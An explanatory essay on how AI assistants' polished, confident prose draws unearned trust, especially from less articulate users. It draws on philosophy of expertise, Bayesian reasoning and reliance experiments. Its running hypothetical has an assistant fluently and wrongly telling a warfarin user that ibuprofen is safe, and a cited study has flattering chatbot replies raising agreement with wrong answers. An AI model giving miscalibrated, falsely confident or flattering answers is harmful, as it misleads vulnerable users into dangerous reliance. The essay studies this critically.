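# Verbal fluency as unearned authority: how assistants' polished language affects less articulate users

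## What is unearned authority, and who is a less articulate user?

Unearned authority is the trust people give a speaker for reasons other than the speaker's demonstrated reliability on the question at hand. Many people treat fluent speech as a sign of knowledge, and among human speakers it sometimes is. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write smooth, grammatical, confident prose on almost any subject, and it reads much the same when the answer is wrong. Less articulate users are people who have trouble with words because they read with difficulty, write in a second language, live with a language impairment or are in acute distress. An assistant's polish may sway these users more than others, but that claim needs evidence about how people behave.

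Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and types to an assistant: "on warfarin. head bad can i the other one, ibu". The assistant replies in four paragraphs. The first explains what warfarin does. The second wrongly tells her that ibuprofen at the usual dose is a suitable painkiller for people on warfarin, when taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The third suggests rest and fluids, and the fourth lists warning signs that call for emergency care, such as a sudden severe headache. The second paragraph's grammar and tone are no different from those of the other three.

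The *fluency* of a reply is how smooth, well formed and easy to follow it is, whether or not it is true. Its *expressed confidence* is how sure it sounds. An *epistemic marker* is a phrase that signals certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" or "I think", and can raise or lower that confidence. A *hedge* is a marker that signals doubt. A text can also sound sure without any marker, because readers take unmarked statements as confident assertions, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Fluency and confidence often occur together, but a reply can have one without the other. "I am not certain that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so please ask a pharmacist" is fluent and hedged, while "ibuprofen ok with warfarin 100%" is clumsy and sure. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one influenced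 the reader.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. An assistant that sounds certain in every paragraph but gets one in four wrong is badly calibrated.

The remaining terms describe how the woman responds. *Deference* is accepting an answer because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. *Reliance* is observable use of the answer, such as agreeing with it, taking the ibuprofen, or not checking. She can make two kinds of error within the same minute. *Overreliance* is relying on a wrong answer, as she would by acting on the second paragraph. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right answer, such as the correct warning in the fourth paragraph.

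### How experiments measure reliance

Researchers can't observe deference directly, so they infer it from reliance, but that inference can be wrong. The woman may take the ibuprofen because the assistant told her to, or because she already believed it was fine.

Most experiments use the judge-advisor set-up, in which a participant (the judge) sees a question, receives advice and gives a final answer. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues object that agreement doesn't separate people who followed the advice from people who already thought the same. Two other measures avoid this problem because participants also answer before they see the advice. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the assistant's. The weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is the distance a person moved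 towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses four hours between doses, reads "eight hours" and settles on seven has moved three of a possible four hours, a weight of 0.75.

The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison between groups. Suppose an assistant presents a false statement about a medicine as true to two groups of 100 people. In the better-informed group, 40 already believed the statement, and 15 of the other 60 switch to believing it. In the less informed group, 60 already believed it, and 10 of the other 40 switch. Final agreement is 55% in the first group and 70% in the second, which looks like a sizeable difference in deference. But the switch fraction is 25% in both groups, so the whole gap comes from what people believed beforehand.

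Some studies ask participants to rate their trust instead. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust, an attitude, does not rise and fall with reliance, an act, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. With every pharmacy shut, the woman might follow an assistant whose trustworthiness she would rate two out of five. Checking behaviour is a better measure of reliance. Researchers can count how often participants click on a source or ask a follow-up question, and they can plant errors in the answers and see who notices. Because experimenters who plant errors know exactly which answers are wrong, they can also compare how often participants rely on the answers with how often the answers are correct.

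A study also has to report both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Suppose a new design cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%, and acceptance of right answers from 90% to 80%. People have become harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad. A study that gave people only wrong answers would have recorded the change as a success.

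These measures fit real conversations poorly. In most of the few experiments on reliance on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, people judge whether a single factual statement is true or false. The reply about warfarin contains a dozen claims, and a reader might accept some and ignore others, or pick up the general idea that painkillers are harmless and act on it a week later. Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring each component of an answer separately, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and measuring outcomes, such as whether the person got what she needed. They also concede that the documented harms from overreliance on language models are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures, which is plausible, but that lack isn't evidence that the harm is common.

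### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "unearned authority" belongs to the philosophy of science. Philip Kitcher's *The Advancement of Science* (1993) analyses how scientists decide whose work to rely on, since nobody can repeat every experiment. Much of the authority that scientists grant each other rests on what Kitcher calls calibration, which is different from the calibration of an assistant's stated confidence. In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions on the subject to judge how far to believe a colleague. In indirect calibration, she uses the opinions of other scientists she has already judged this way. In both cases, someone has compared the colleague's claims with an independent view of the subject.

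Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson might choose between rival specialists, places academic degrees, professional accreditations and work experience in Kitcher's category of unearned authority. "Unearned" is milder than it sounds, because Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts. The people who award a degree have satisfied themselves that the student has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field. A patient who trusts a doctor because of a diploma is relying on an examiner's earlier test of that doctor.

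Applying the phrase "unearned authority" to the way someone talks stretches it, but *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (Allchin, 1999) helps make the connection. It treats a scientist's personal credibility as a "vicarious selector", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for an indirect test that stands in for a direct one, as a blind man's cane stands in for walking into the wall. The best-founded way to judge credibility is by track record, on the reasoning that a person whose reports have held up before will probably be right again. Judging a stranger by their institution adds another inductive step, since it assumes that good institutions tend to hire reliable people. Allchin adds that in practice people may also go by "assurance or quality of voice", personality or manners. Whether those cues track reliability is an empirical question, and they are especially dangerous because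 someone can fake them to promote an unsupported claim.

Authority that an assistant gains from fluency is unearned, like authority gained from a confident voice. An assistant can still earn authority through a record of accuracy. If testers asked it a thousand questions about drug interactions and it got 990 right, a user who knew this would have an excellent reason to accept its next answer on drug interactions. A user who accepted the same answer because it was well worded would be relying on unearned authority, even if the answer were true. The mistake is in the user's reason for believing the answer, and it causes harm when the answer is false.

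### Who counts as less articulate

Allchin advises anyone who depends on testimony, "Don't just hear: interfere." Scientists ask questions at conference talks, approach the speaker over coffee and send e-mails about the controls. A user could do the same with an assistant by writing, "But my doctor said no anti-inflammatories. Are you sure?" This check takes an articulate person ten seconds. The woman with the headache may not be able to put such a question into words, even if something about the second paragraph bothers her.

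A less articulate user is someone who, in a given exchange, has trouble putting a question, doubt or objection into words. The term describes a person in a particular situation and implies nothing about their intelligence. An engineer who argues brilliantly in Tamil may manage only fragments in English, and someone who is usually eloquent may be barely coherent during a panic attack. The setting can also make people less articulate, as the linguist William Labov showed with children who said almost nothing in a formal interview but talked freely outside it.

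The conditions that make people less articulate differ from one another in ways that matter for this subject:

- Low literacy is difficulty with reading and writing. A person may speak with ease and still struggle through four paragraphs of text.
- People who write in a second language may know exactly what they want to ask and lack the words for it. They may also miss the difference between "should be safe" and "is safe".
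- Aphasia is an impairment of language that follows damage to the brain, most often from a stroke. People with aphasia can know what they mean and be unable to find the word, and many also have trouble understanding what they read or hear.
- Dementia is a lasting decline in mental abilities that can affect memory and judgment as well as language, so a person may forget a warning soon after reading it.
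- Panic is temporary. It can take away patience and attention from someone who has no lasting difficulty with language at all.

To get through the exchange safely, the woman had to ask her question, understand the reply, notice that part of it seemed wrong, and say so. Working in a second language may mostly make it harder for her to ask and object, while dementia may impair all four steps. Results from second-language readers therefore cannot be assumed to apply to people with aphasia, and a remedy that helps one group, such as a longer explanation of the risks, may burden another.

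### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about less articulate users tend to conflate three claims: that these users defer more in general, that fluent or confident wording increases their deference more than other people's, and that each error harms them more. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

General deference can be unrelated to style. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose. Someone who expects her own judgment to be wrong, or who finds checking slow and tiring, will take more advice however it is phrased.

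The claim about wording concerns *moderation*, a difference between groups in the size of an effect rather than in their average level. Suppose an experimenter shows wrong answers to two groups, in a confident version and a hedged one, and counts how many people accept each version. The figures are invented.

| Group | Accept when confident | Accept when hedged | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
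| A | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| B, without moderation | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B, with moderation | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

In the first version of group B, people accept far more wrong answers than people in group A, but confident wording raises acceptance by 10 points in both groups. In the second version, it raises acceptance by 25 points in group B, 15 more than in group A. Only the second version would support the idea that confident wording affects group B more. Researchers who showed both groups only confident answers could not distinguish the two versions, because in both, group A would accept 50% of the wrong answers and group B would accept 70%.

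Even a study with all four cells can mislead, because the result depends on whether researchers compare percentage points or proportions. In the case without moderation, confident wording adds 10 points to acceptance in each group, but that is a proportional increase of a quarter in group A and only a sixth in group B. Researchers have to say which comparison they mean. Results can also mislead when acceptance is already close to 100%. If a group accepts 95% of wrong answers even when they are hedged, confident wording can add at most five points, so the most deferential people will appear almost unaffected by it.

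Sample size is a harder problem. With 100 people in each cell, each judging one answer, the 15-point gap in the last row has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the experiment could easily miss it. The same 400 people would usually be enough to show that group B defers more on average. An 80% chance of detecting the moderation itself requires roughly 330 people per cell, or about 1,300 in all. Asking each person about many answers reduces that number, but half of the participants must still come from group B, and recruiting hundreds of people with aphasia is harder than recruiting hundreds of students. When a small study finds "no difference in the effect", that is often weak evidence that no difference exists.

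The claim about harm is separate too, and it bears directly on what designers should do. In the version of the table without moderation, imagine that each group receives a thousand answers, of which a hundred are wrong. With confident wording, group A accepts 50 wrong answers and group B accepts 70. Hedging prevents ten of these errors in each group. But an accepted error might do three times as much harm in group B, perhaps because its members find it hard to describe their symptoms to an emergency operator. Hedging would then prevent three times as much harm in group B, even though it prevented the same number of errors in both groups. A hedge may also lead people to reject correct answers. If the woman with the headache ignores a correct warning because it was hedged, that mistake may harm her more than it would a more articulate user.

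## When is fluency good evidence that a speaker knows?

Fluency is good evidence of knowledge when people who know the answer speak fluently much more often than people who don't. This is often true of human speakers, because years of work in a subject give people both knowledge and the ability to talk about it easily. Fluency stops being good evidence when speakers can learn to talk about a subject without knowing it well. It is barely evidence at all when an AI assistant writes equally well whether it is right or wrong.

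Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a listener thinks a stranger has an even chance of being an expert. Suppose also that experts sound fluent 90% of the time and non-experts 30% of the time (invented figures). Of 200 such strangers, 100 are experts, and 90 of those sound fluent. The other 100 are not experts, and 30 of those sound fluent. So 90 of the 120 fluent speakers are experts, and hearing a fluent answer should raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 75%. With K for "knows" and F for "sounds fluent", the same sum is:

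P(K | F) = P(F | K) × P(K) / [P(F | K) × P(K) + P(F | not K) × P(not K)] = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

The result depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. The listener multiplies the initial odds that the speaker is an expert by this ratio, so even odds become three to one. If experts and non-experts sounded fluent equally often, the ratio would be 1, and even an impressively fluent answer would leave the odds unchanged.

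### Polish that a speaker can learn separately

The worry that people can learn to sound knowledgeable is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias* (in a 1925 translation). The orator Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept drugs or surgery after their doctor failed to. He also says that an orator would beat a doctor if they competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician. Socrates then gets him to agree that this works only on a crowd that doesn't know medicine. Someone ignorant of medicine is therefore more convincing to other ignorant people than a doctor is.

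In Gorgias's boast about the bedside, his eloquence gets a patient to accept a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. In his boast about the assembly, no medical knowledge backs his eloquence. The listeners have equally poor reasons for agreeing in both cases, but the patient gets the right treatment.

Gorgias offers to teach his skill to anyone who wants it, and fluency is weaker evidence of knowledge when people can buy training in it. Goldman reports the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide to expertise where people pay well for demeanour itself. They did so in the days of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric, and they do so now in courts where each side hires its own expert witnesses. In the example above, suppose that coaching raises the share of non-experts who sound fluent from 30% to 80%. The likelihood ratio falls from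 3 to about 1.1. A juror who thought a witness had a 50% chance of being an expert should then raise that estimate only to 53% after hearing fluent testimony, but a juror who hasn't noticed the coaching will still raise it to 75%.

### A novice with two experts, and a user with one assistant

Goldman discusses how a layperson can judge between two experts who contradict each other when the layperson has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in those opinions to settle the matter. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

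The experts' arguments are hard for a layperson to use because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the layperson cannot check. But if a layperson sees one expert answer every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is a reasonable though inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Goldman also accepts "quickness and smoothness" in the replies as a far more tenuous sign. A speaker who answers at once may have met the objection before and thought it through. Goldman adds that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

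Levy (2024) takes a harsher view in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, which fall short of expertise. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts can debate too. The main example is the public dispute over climate change, where some debaters may be working for an industry. Smoothness is probably better evidence of expertise in an ordinary consultation, where nobody has rehearsed to win.

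Levy also doubts that Goldman's other criteria can help someone who has no idea whom to trust. For instance, a layperson can't judge whether experts agree for good reasons without knowing how much experts in that field ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise. People can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A user with a good pharmacist can ask whether the assistant's advice is sound, but the criteria offer much less to a user who has nobody to ask.

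The woman on warfarin from the earlier example is also worse placed than Goldman's layperson because she reads a single reply, with no opponent to challenge it. Smoothness had some value in the debate because the speaker was answering an opponent. The woman could raise an objection herself if she found the words, but a fluent answer would help her only if the assistant handled objections less smoothly when it was wrong.

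She might ask a second assistant instead. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second opinion adds something only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes adds nothing, even if the guru is very reliable. Suppose the first assistant is right 80% of the time, and the second agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Agreement then raises the probability that the first assistant is right from 80% to 86%. If the second agreed with right and wrong answers equally often, the probability would stay at 80%. Two assistants that learned from much of the same text may make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

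### How a clear explanation ends the search

Fluent text may also affect how long people keep thinking. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen notes that nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often go by feeling, and keep thinking about a subject until it feels clear. This is sensible for people with limited attention, but a subject can feel clear to someone who doesn't understand it.

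Someone who understands a subject sees how its parts connect and can explain it easily, so a manipulator tries to give people that sense of ease. The explanation only has to feel complete enough that the reader stops looking before finding the flaw. A manipulator can also leave out awkward facts that an honest teacher has to include.

Nguyen's two cases, conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use, don't involve AI. The scores are relevant because they can mislead people without anyone intending it. Nguyen compares such systems to an excellent pastry shop, which makes it harder to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. An assistant's prose could mislead in the same way. The first paragraph of the warfarin reply correctly explains what the drug does. A reader who follows it may feel that she understands her situation and be less likely to question the false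 claim about ibuprofen that comes next. Nguyen presents the underlying idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

The same paper reports a defence of fluency by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach. They study how easily a person takes in a statement, which depends partly on familiarity. Using a Bayesian analysis, they conclude that ease is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true ones rises. That seems to support trusting the prose of an assistant that is right four times out of five.

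But the defence is most convincing when ease comes from familiarity. If most of what people hear is true, most of what they have heard many times is true too. Good wording can make a statement easy to take in even when the reader has never seen it before. Nguyen mentions studies in which people were more likely to believe statements in a more legible font, although the font has no connection with whether a statement is true. Users have a reason to believe an assistant that is usually right, but the ease of reading its answers adds little to that reason.

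### Mistaking plain or halting speech for ignorance

Listeners who overrate polish also tend to underrate people who lack it. In *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972), Labov contrasts two speakers his team interviewed in Harlem. The interviewer asks one of them, Larry H., a fifteen-year-old member of a street group called the Jets, what happens after death. Larry argues in the vernacular, with a good deal of swearing, that nobody goes to heaven. He reasons that people picture God in all sorts of colours, so nobody really knows there is a God, and without a God there is no heaven. When the interviewer asks how there could then be a hell, Larry replies at once that hell is right here.

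Charles M., a college-educated adult, talks about dreams and witchcraft in careful standard English and qualifies nearly everything. Labov thinks he takes a hundred words to say little more than "But I believe in witchcraft." Yet Charles strikes listeners as intelligent and well educated, and Labov says that middle-class listeners rate speakers like him very highly for job suitability. Labov thinks this is because listeners know that educated people talk this way and are "inclined to credit them with saying something intelligent".

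In this contrast, the more polished speaker expresses less confidence. Charles hedges constantly and Larry sounds much surer, but on Labov's account Charles makes the better impression. The comparison is a selective illustration, since Labov chose both passages and says that he offers no systematic figures. He also admits that Larry bends the rules of logic, since "nobody knows whether God exists" does not imply that God doesn't exist. The passages show that a wordy answer can contain less argument than a blunt one, but not how often listeners mistake the wordy answer for the better-argued one.

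In Labov's other example, Clarence Robins, a skilled interviewer who had grown up in Harlem, asked eight-year-old Leon about fighting and got almost nothing except "Nope". Robins then tried again, bringing potato chips and Leon's best friend, Gregory. He sat on the floor so that he no longer towered over the boys, and he introduced rude words and forbidden topics. This time the boys had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other. Robins changed several things at once with one child, so nobody can tell which of them mattered, but the second conversation shows that Leon's earlier silence did not come from a lack of language. Labov thinks that a child in a formal interview has learned to say as little as possible, because an adult can hold anything he says against him.

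By Bayes' rule, a listener who ignores such explanations can misjudge how likely a halting speaker is to be an expert. With the figures used earlier, 10 of the 100 experts and 70 of the 100 non-experts speak haltingly, so a halting speaker has a 12.5% chance of being an expert. Now suppose the speakers are using a second language, and only 30 of the 100 experts and 10 of the 100 non-experts sound fluent. Then 70 of the 160 halting speakers are experts, or 44%. A listener who applies the first-language figures to these speakers will underestimate that chance by more than 30 points.

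In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses *credibility deficit* for believing a speaker less than they deserve, and *credibility excess* for believing them more than they deserve. She is mainly concerned with deficits caused by prejudice, such as when a jury disbelieves a witness because he is black. An innocent misjudgment can also cause a deficit, but she doesn't count it as an injustice of this kind. She also doesn't think an excess usually wrongs the speaker, though it can be a burden, as when patients expect a family doctor to answer questions that call for a specialist.

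The same user could make both mistakes in a conversation with an assistant. The woman with the headache may give too much credit to the polished reply and too little to her own half-formed thought that her doctor once warned her about anti-inflammatories. We would need empirical evidence beyond Fricker's concepts and Labov's interviews to know whether people discount a doubt because they cannot word it well.

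### Why an assistant's fluency carries almost no information

Suppose an assistant gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, and sounds fluent in 98% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 784 of those sound fluent. The other 200 are wrong, and 194 of those sound fluent. So 784 of the 978 fluent answers are right, which is 80.2%. A user who knew the assistant's record would have said 80% before reading the reply, so its fluency gives her almost no evidence that it is right.

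These figures are also invented, but the argument depends only on real assistants' wrong answers reading about as well as their right ones. It would not apply to a small or outdated model that produced nonsense whenever it didn't know the answer, because that model's fluency would be useful evidence that it knew.

People may treat an assistant's fluency as evidence that it knows, a habit that works reasonably well with human speakers but can mislead them here. The table compares the true probability that a fluent answer is right with the estimate of a reader who knows the assistant's overall accuracy but treats its fluency like a person's, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

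| Share of answers that are right | Probability that a fluent answer is right | Estimate of a reader who uses the human ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |

The habit of trusting polished language harms readers mostly on questions that the assistant handles badly. It lowers a reader's accuracy by only three points when the assistant is nearly always right, but leaves the reader 25 points too trusting when the assistant is right half the time.

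### Has the assistant earned deference anyway?

One could object that the concern about style is misplaced, because current models' answers are often better informed than those of the user or anyone the user can readily ask. If so, users are right to defer to those answers, and it hardly matters if good prose helps persuade them.

A diagnosis study from October 2026 strongly supports this reply. It tested MAI-DxO, the system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in a paper in *Science*, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a separate set of emergency department cases. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases and 80% of the emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors did far worse, according to 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS,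 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), published on a Korean news site. They correctly diagnosed 22% of the journal cases unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and they got 47% of the emergency cases right.

The doctors were generalists, while hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. That limits what we can conclude from the study about the best human care, but it matters less to a patient who can see only a generalist. Such a patient would have good reason, based on MAI-DxO's record, to give its diagnosis more weight than the generalist's.

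However, that record belongs to a particular system, MAI-DxO, so a user cannot simply credit the assistant on her phone with the 83%. MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, one of whom must argue against the diagnosis the others favour. A Chinese-language account of the study, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO identified the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit as relevant, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. Plain models are not necessarily poor at diagnosis, though. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, which the five-doctor arrangement then amplified.

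The record also comes from simulated cases in which the system could request findings and test results, and according to EconoTimes, the study did not establish outcomes for patients. The woman with the headache typed a few fragments to ask whether she could take a pill. The diagnosis study does not show whether an assistant would be more reliable on her question than on a rare disease, because warfarin and ibuprofen is a well-known combination, or less reliable, because she has told it so little.

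Philosophers disagree about how much a user should defer to an assistant, even one with an excellent record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) examines the view that the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons altogether. A good argument for this view is that adding her own judgment can make a user less accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user would get 50 right. If she overrules it on ten questions picked at random, she swaps eight expected right answers for five, and her expected total falls from 80 to 77.

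That changes if she overrules the assistant only when she has a particular reason. If she does so on five questions, and she is right on four and the assistant is right on the fifth, her total rises to 83. Lange therefore prefers to treat a system's output as a strong reason that the user adds to her own. The user should defer by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when she has reasons that the system probably hasn't considered.

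The woman's memory of her doctor's warning is a reason of the last kind. She can act on it without putting it into words, by leaving the ibuprofen in the cupboard. But Lange warns that users may assume a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. He also points out that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that might reveal a weak answer from a human expert.

Lange's conditions do not include polished language. If two assistants are each right about drug interactions 90% of the time, a user should trust them equally, even if one writes elegantly and the other clumsily. A user who is 97% sure of the elegant assistant's answers and 70% sure of the clumsy one's will check the first too little and may reject good advice from the second.

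A user still has to find out what the record is. Goldman thinks that past record may be a layperson's best evidence, because anyone can later check many claims that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. People who use assistants make this sort of check all the time, when they find that a recipe works or that a phone setting is where the assistant said it was.

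Bad health advice is harder to catch than a bad recipe. Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on an assistant's advice may not bleed, and so may never learn that the advice was wrong. Nguyen similarly points out that bridge builders discover a bad theory when their bridges fall down, while errors in other fields can go unnoticed for years. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about recipes and phone settings but 70% of the time about drug interactions. A user who has seen only its successes with recipes may expect 95% on both. Her trust would be based on the assistant's record rather than its prose, but it would still be 25 points too high for drug interactions.

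## Does fluent, confident text make people defer more?

People are more likely to believe an assistant's answer when it sounds confident or is longer, even if it is no more likely to be right. A friendly tone and a chatbot layout may have similar effects, but the evidence is weaker. The effect of fluency alone is harder to establish because researchers studying assistants have usually changed something else along with it, such as the amount of information in the answer. In some settings, people trust a confident-sounding machine less than its track record warrants.

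### What research on people predicts

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement *processing fluency*. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested its effect on belief by showing participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often.

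The best-replicated result of this kind is that people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found an effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average rating above about two-thirds of the others. But readers who half remember a claim may also think another source has confirmed it, so ease of reading may not explain the whole effect.

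Meyer and colleagues (2015) found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on how well people solved trick maths problems. They pooled a well-known 2007 experiment, which had suggested that such fonts help, supposedly because the effort makes people think harder, with 16 attempts to repeat it. Designers therefore can't expect users to become more careful just because a text is hard to read.

An experiment on rhyme comes closer to testing the effect of good prose than experiments on legible type do. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated "woes unite foes" as a more accurate account of human behaviour than "woes unite enemies", though the two mean the same thing. The advantage shrank when the researchers told participants to judge the claim and disregard its poetic qualities.

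Expressed confidence influences people through a different habit, the *confidence heuristic*, in which listeners assume a confident speaker is knowledgeable until they learn otherwise. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses who were sure or unsure of what they had seen. Readers found the sure witnesses more credible at first. Once readers learned that a witness had got a detail wrong, the witness lost more credibility if they had been sure of it, and could end up less credible than one who had been unsure.

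Later experiments repeated this pattern and found limits to it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see their results, but kept their influence when that information was missing or costly. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested people were in buying data on past performance, which could have exposed the inaccuracy. Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that overconfident people were penalized for confidence they had put into words, but mostly not for confidence they had conveyed through their manner. An assistant's polished language may work like a confident manner. In the warfarin reply, the assistant never says it is certain about ibuprofen, so the woman with the headache can't fault it for claiming certainty.

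In a third line of research, on courtroom testimony, Erickson and colleagues (1978) wrote the same testimony in two styles. In the "powerless" style, the witness hesitated and used hedges such as "sort of" and intensifiers such as "very". The "powerful" style left these out, and students found it more credible. Later studies mostly agree that hedges and hesitations make a speaker less credible, while intensifiers do so less consistently. The experiment can't separate the effects of fluency and expressed confidence, because the powerless witness both hesitated, which reduces fluency, and hedged, which reduces expressed confidence.

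Hedges can also increase trust. Jensen (2008) found that readers trusted cancer researchers more when news reports included the limits of their work and attributed those caveats to the researchers. Readers may expect scientists to be careful and so see their hedges as a sign of competence. It is unclear whether users expect an assistant to talk like a witness or like a scientist.

### How sure the answer sounds, and how long it is

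Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested both cues on text written by language models. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each one 40 questions, with an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few knew the subjects well, so they had to judge mainly from the text.

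In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. To test how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers measured how often they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and participants scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities for each possible answer, which users normally never see, scored 75% to 78% on the same measure. The explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

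Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also overestimated how often the models were right, though some of that was probably reasonable. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the selected questions right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too optimistic even if the prose had no effect on them.

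In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave no reasons. The middle ones had typical lengths of 24 to 34 words, and the longest 64 to 115. Another 179 people each saw 40 questions, with one version of the explanation for each.

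Participants' confidence rose with each step towards more confident wording, for all three models, and with each increase in length. For every model, the data were more than 100 times as probable if wording had an effect as if it had none, which is very strong evidence. The corresponding ratio was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against bare answers. These ratios measure the evidence that an effect exists rather than its size, so a small effect can have a large ratio.

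Long explanations raised participants' confidence in both right and wrong answers but didn't help them tell the two apart. For pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare answers, a gap more consistent with no true difference than with a real one. Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations raise reliance.

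Length is a poor stand-in for fluency, though, because the longer explanations also gave more reasons. It is sensible for a reader to become more confident after seeing a reason, even if she can't tell that the reason is bad. The wording comparison is much better controlled. Among the shortest answers, "I am sure that the answer is A" and "I am not sure that the answer is A" differ by one word, so the comparison separates the effect of expressed confidence from that of content and almost entirely from that of length. Because the two statements are equally fluent, it provides no evidence about polish. Rathi and colleagues (2025) also found that people relied more on statements without a hedge.

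Steyvers and colleagues also measured reliance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answers, and 82% of these matched the model's. This high level of agreement was mostly justified. When their answers differed from the model's, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Warmth, voice and layout

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people agree more with a friendly chatbot. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the six. Some participants saw a neutral answer. The others saw the same answer rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional words, and end with an offer to explore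 the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version agreed with it more. Their odds of agreeing were about twice as high, which would raise agreement from 40% to 58%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error running from an 8% increase in the odds to an almost fourfold increase.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but a simpler reading is that people agree more with a warm chatbot whether it is right or wrong. They estimate that warmth raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer to about 1.9 times what they were, nearly the same as for a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). Warmth also didn't measurably reduce the number of questions people got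 right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so a participant who agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong one.

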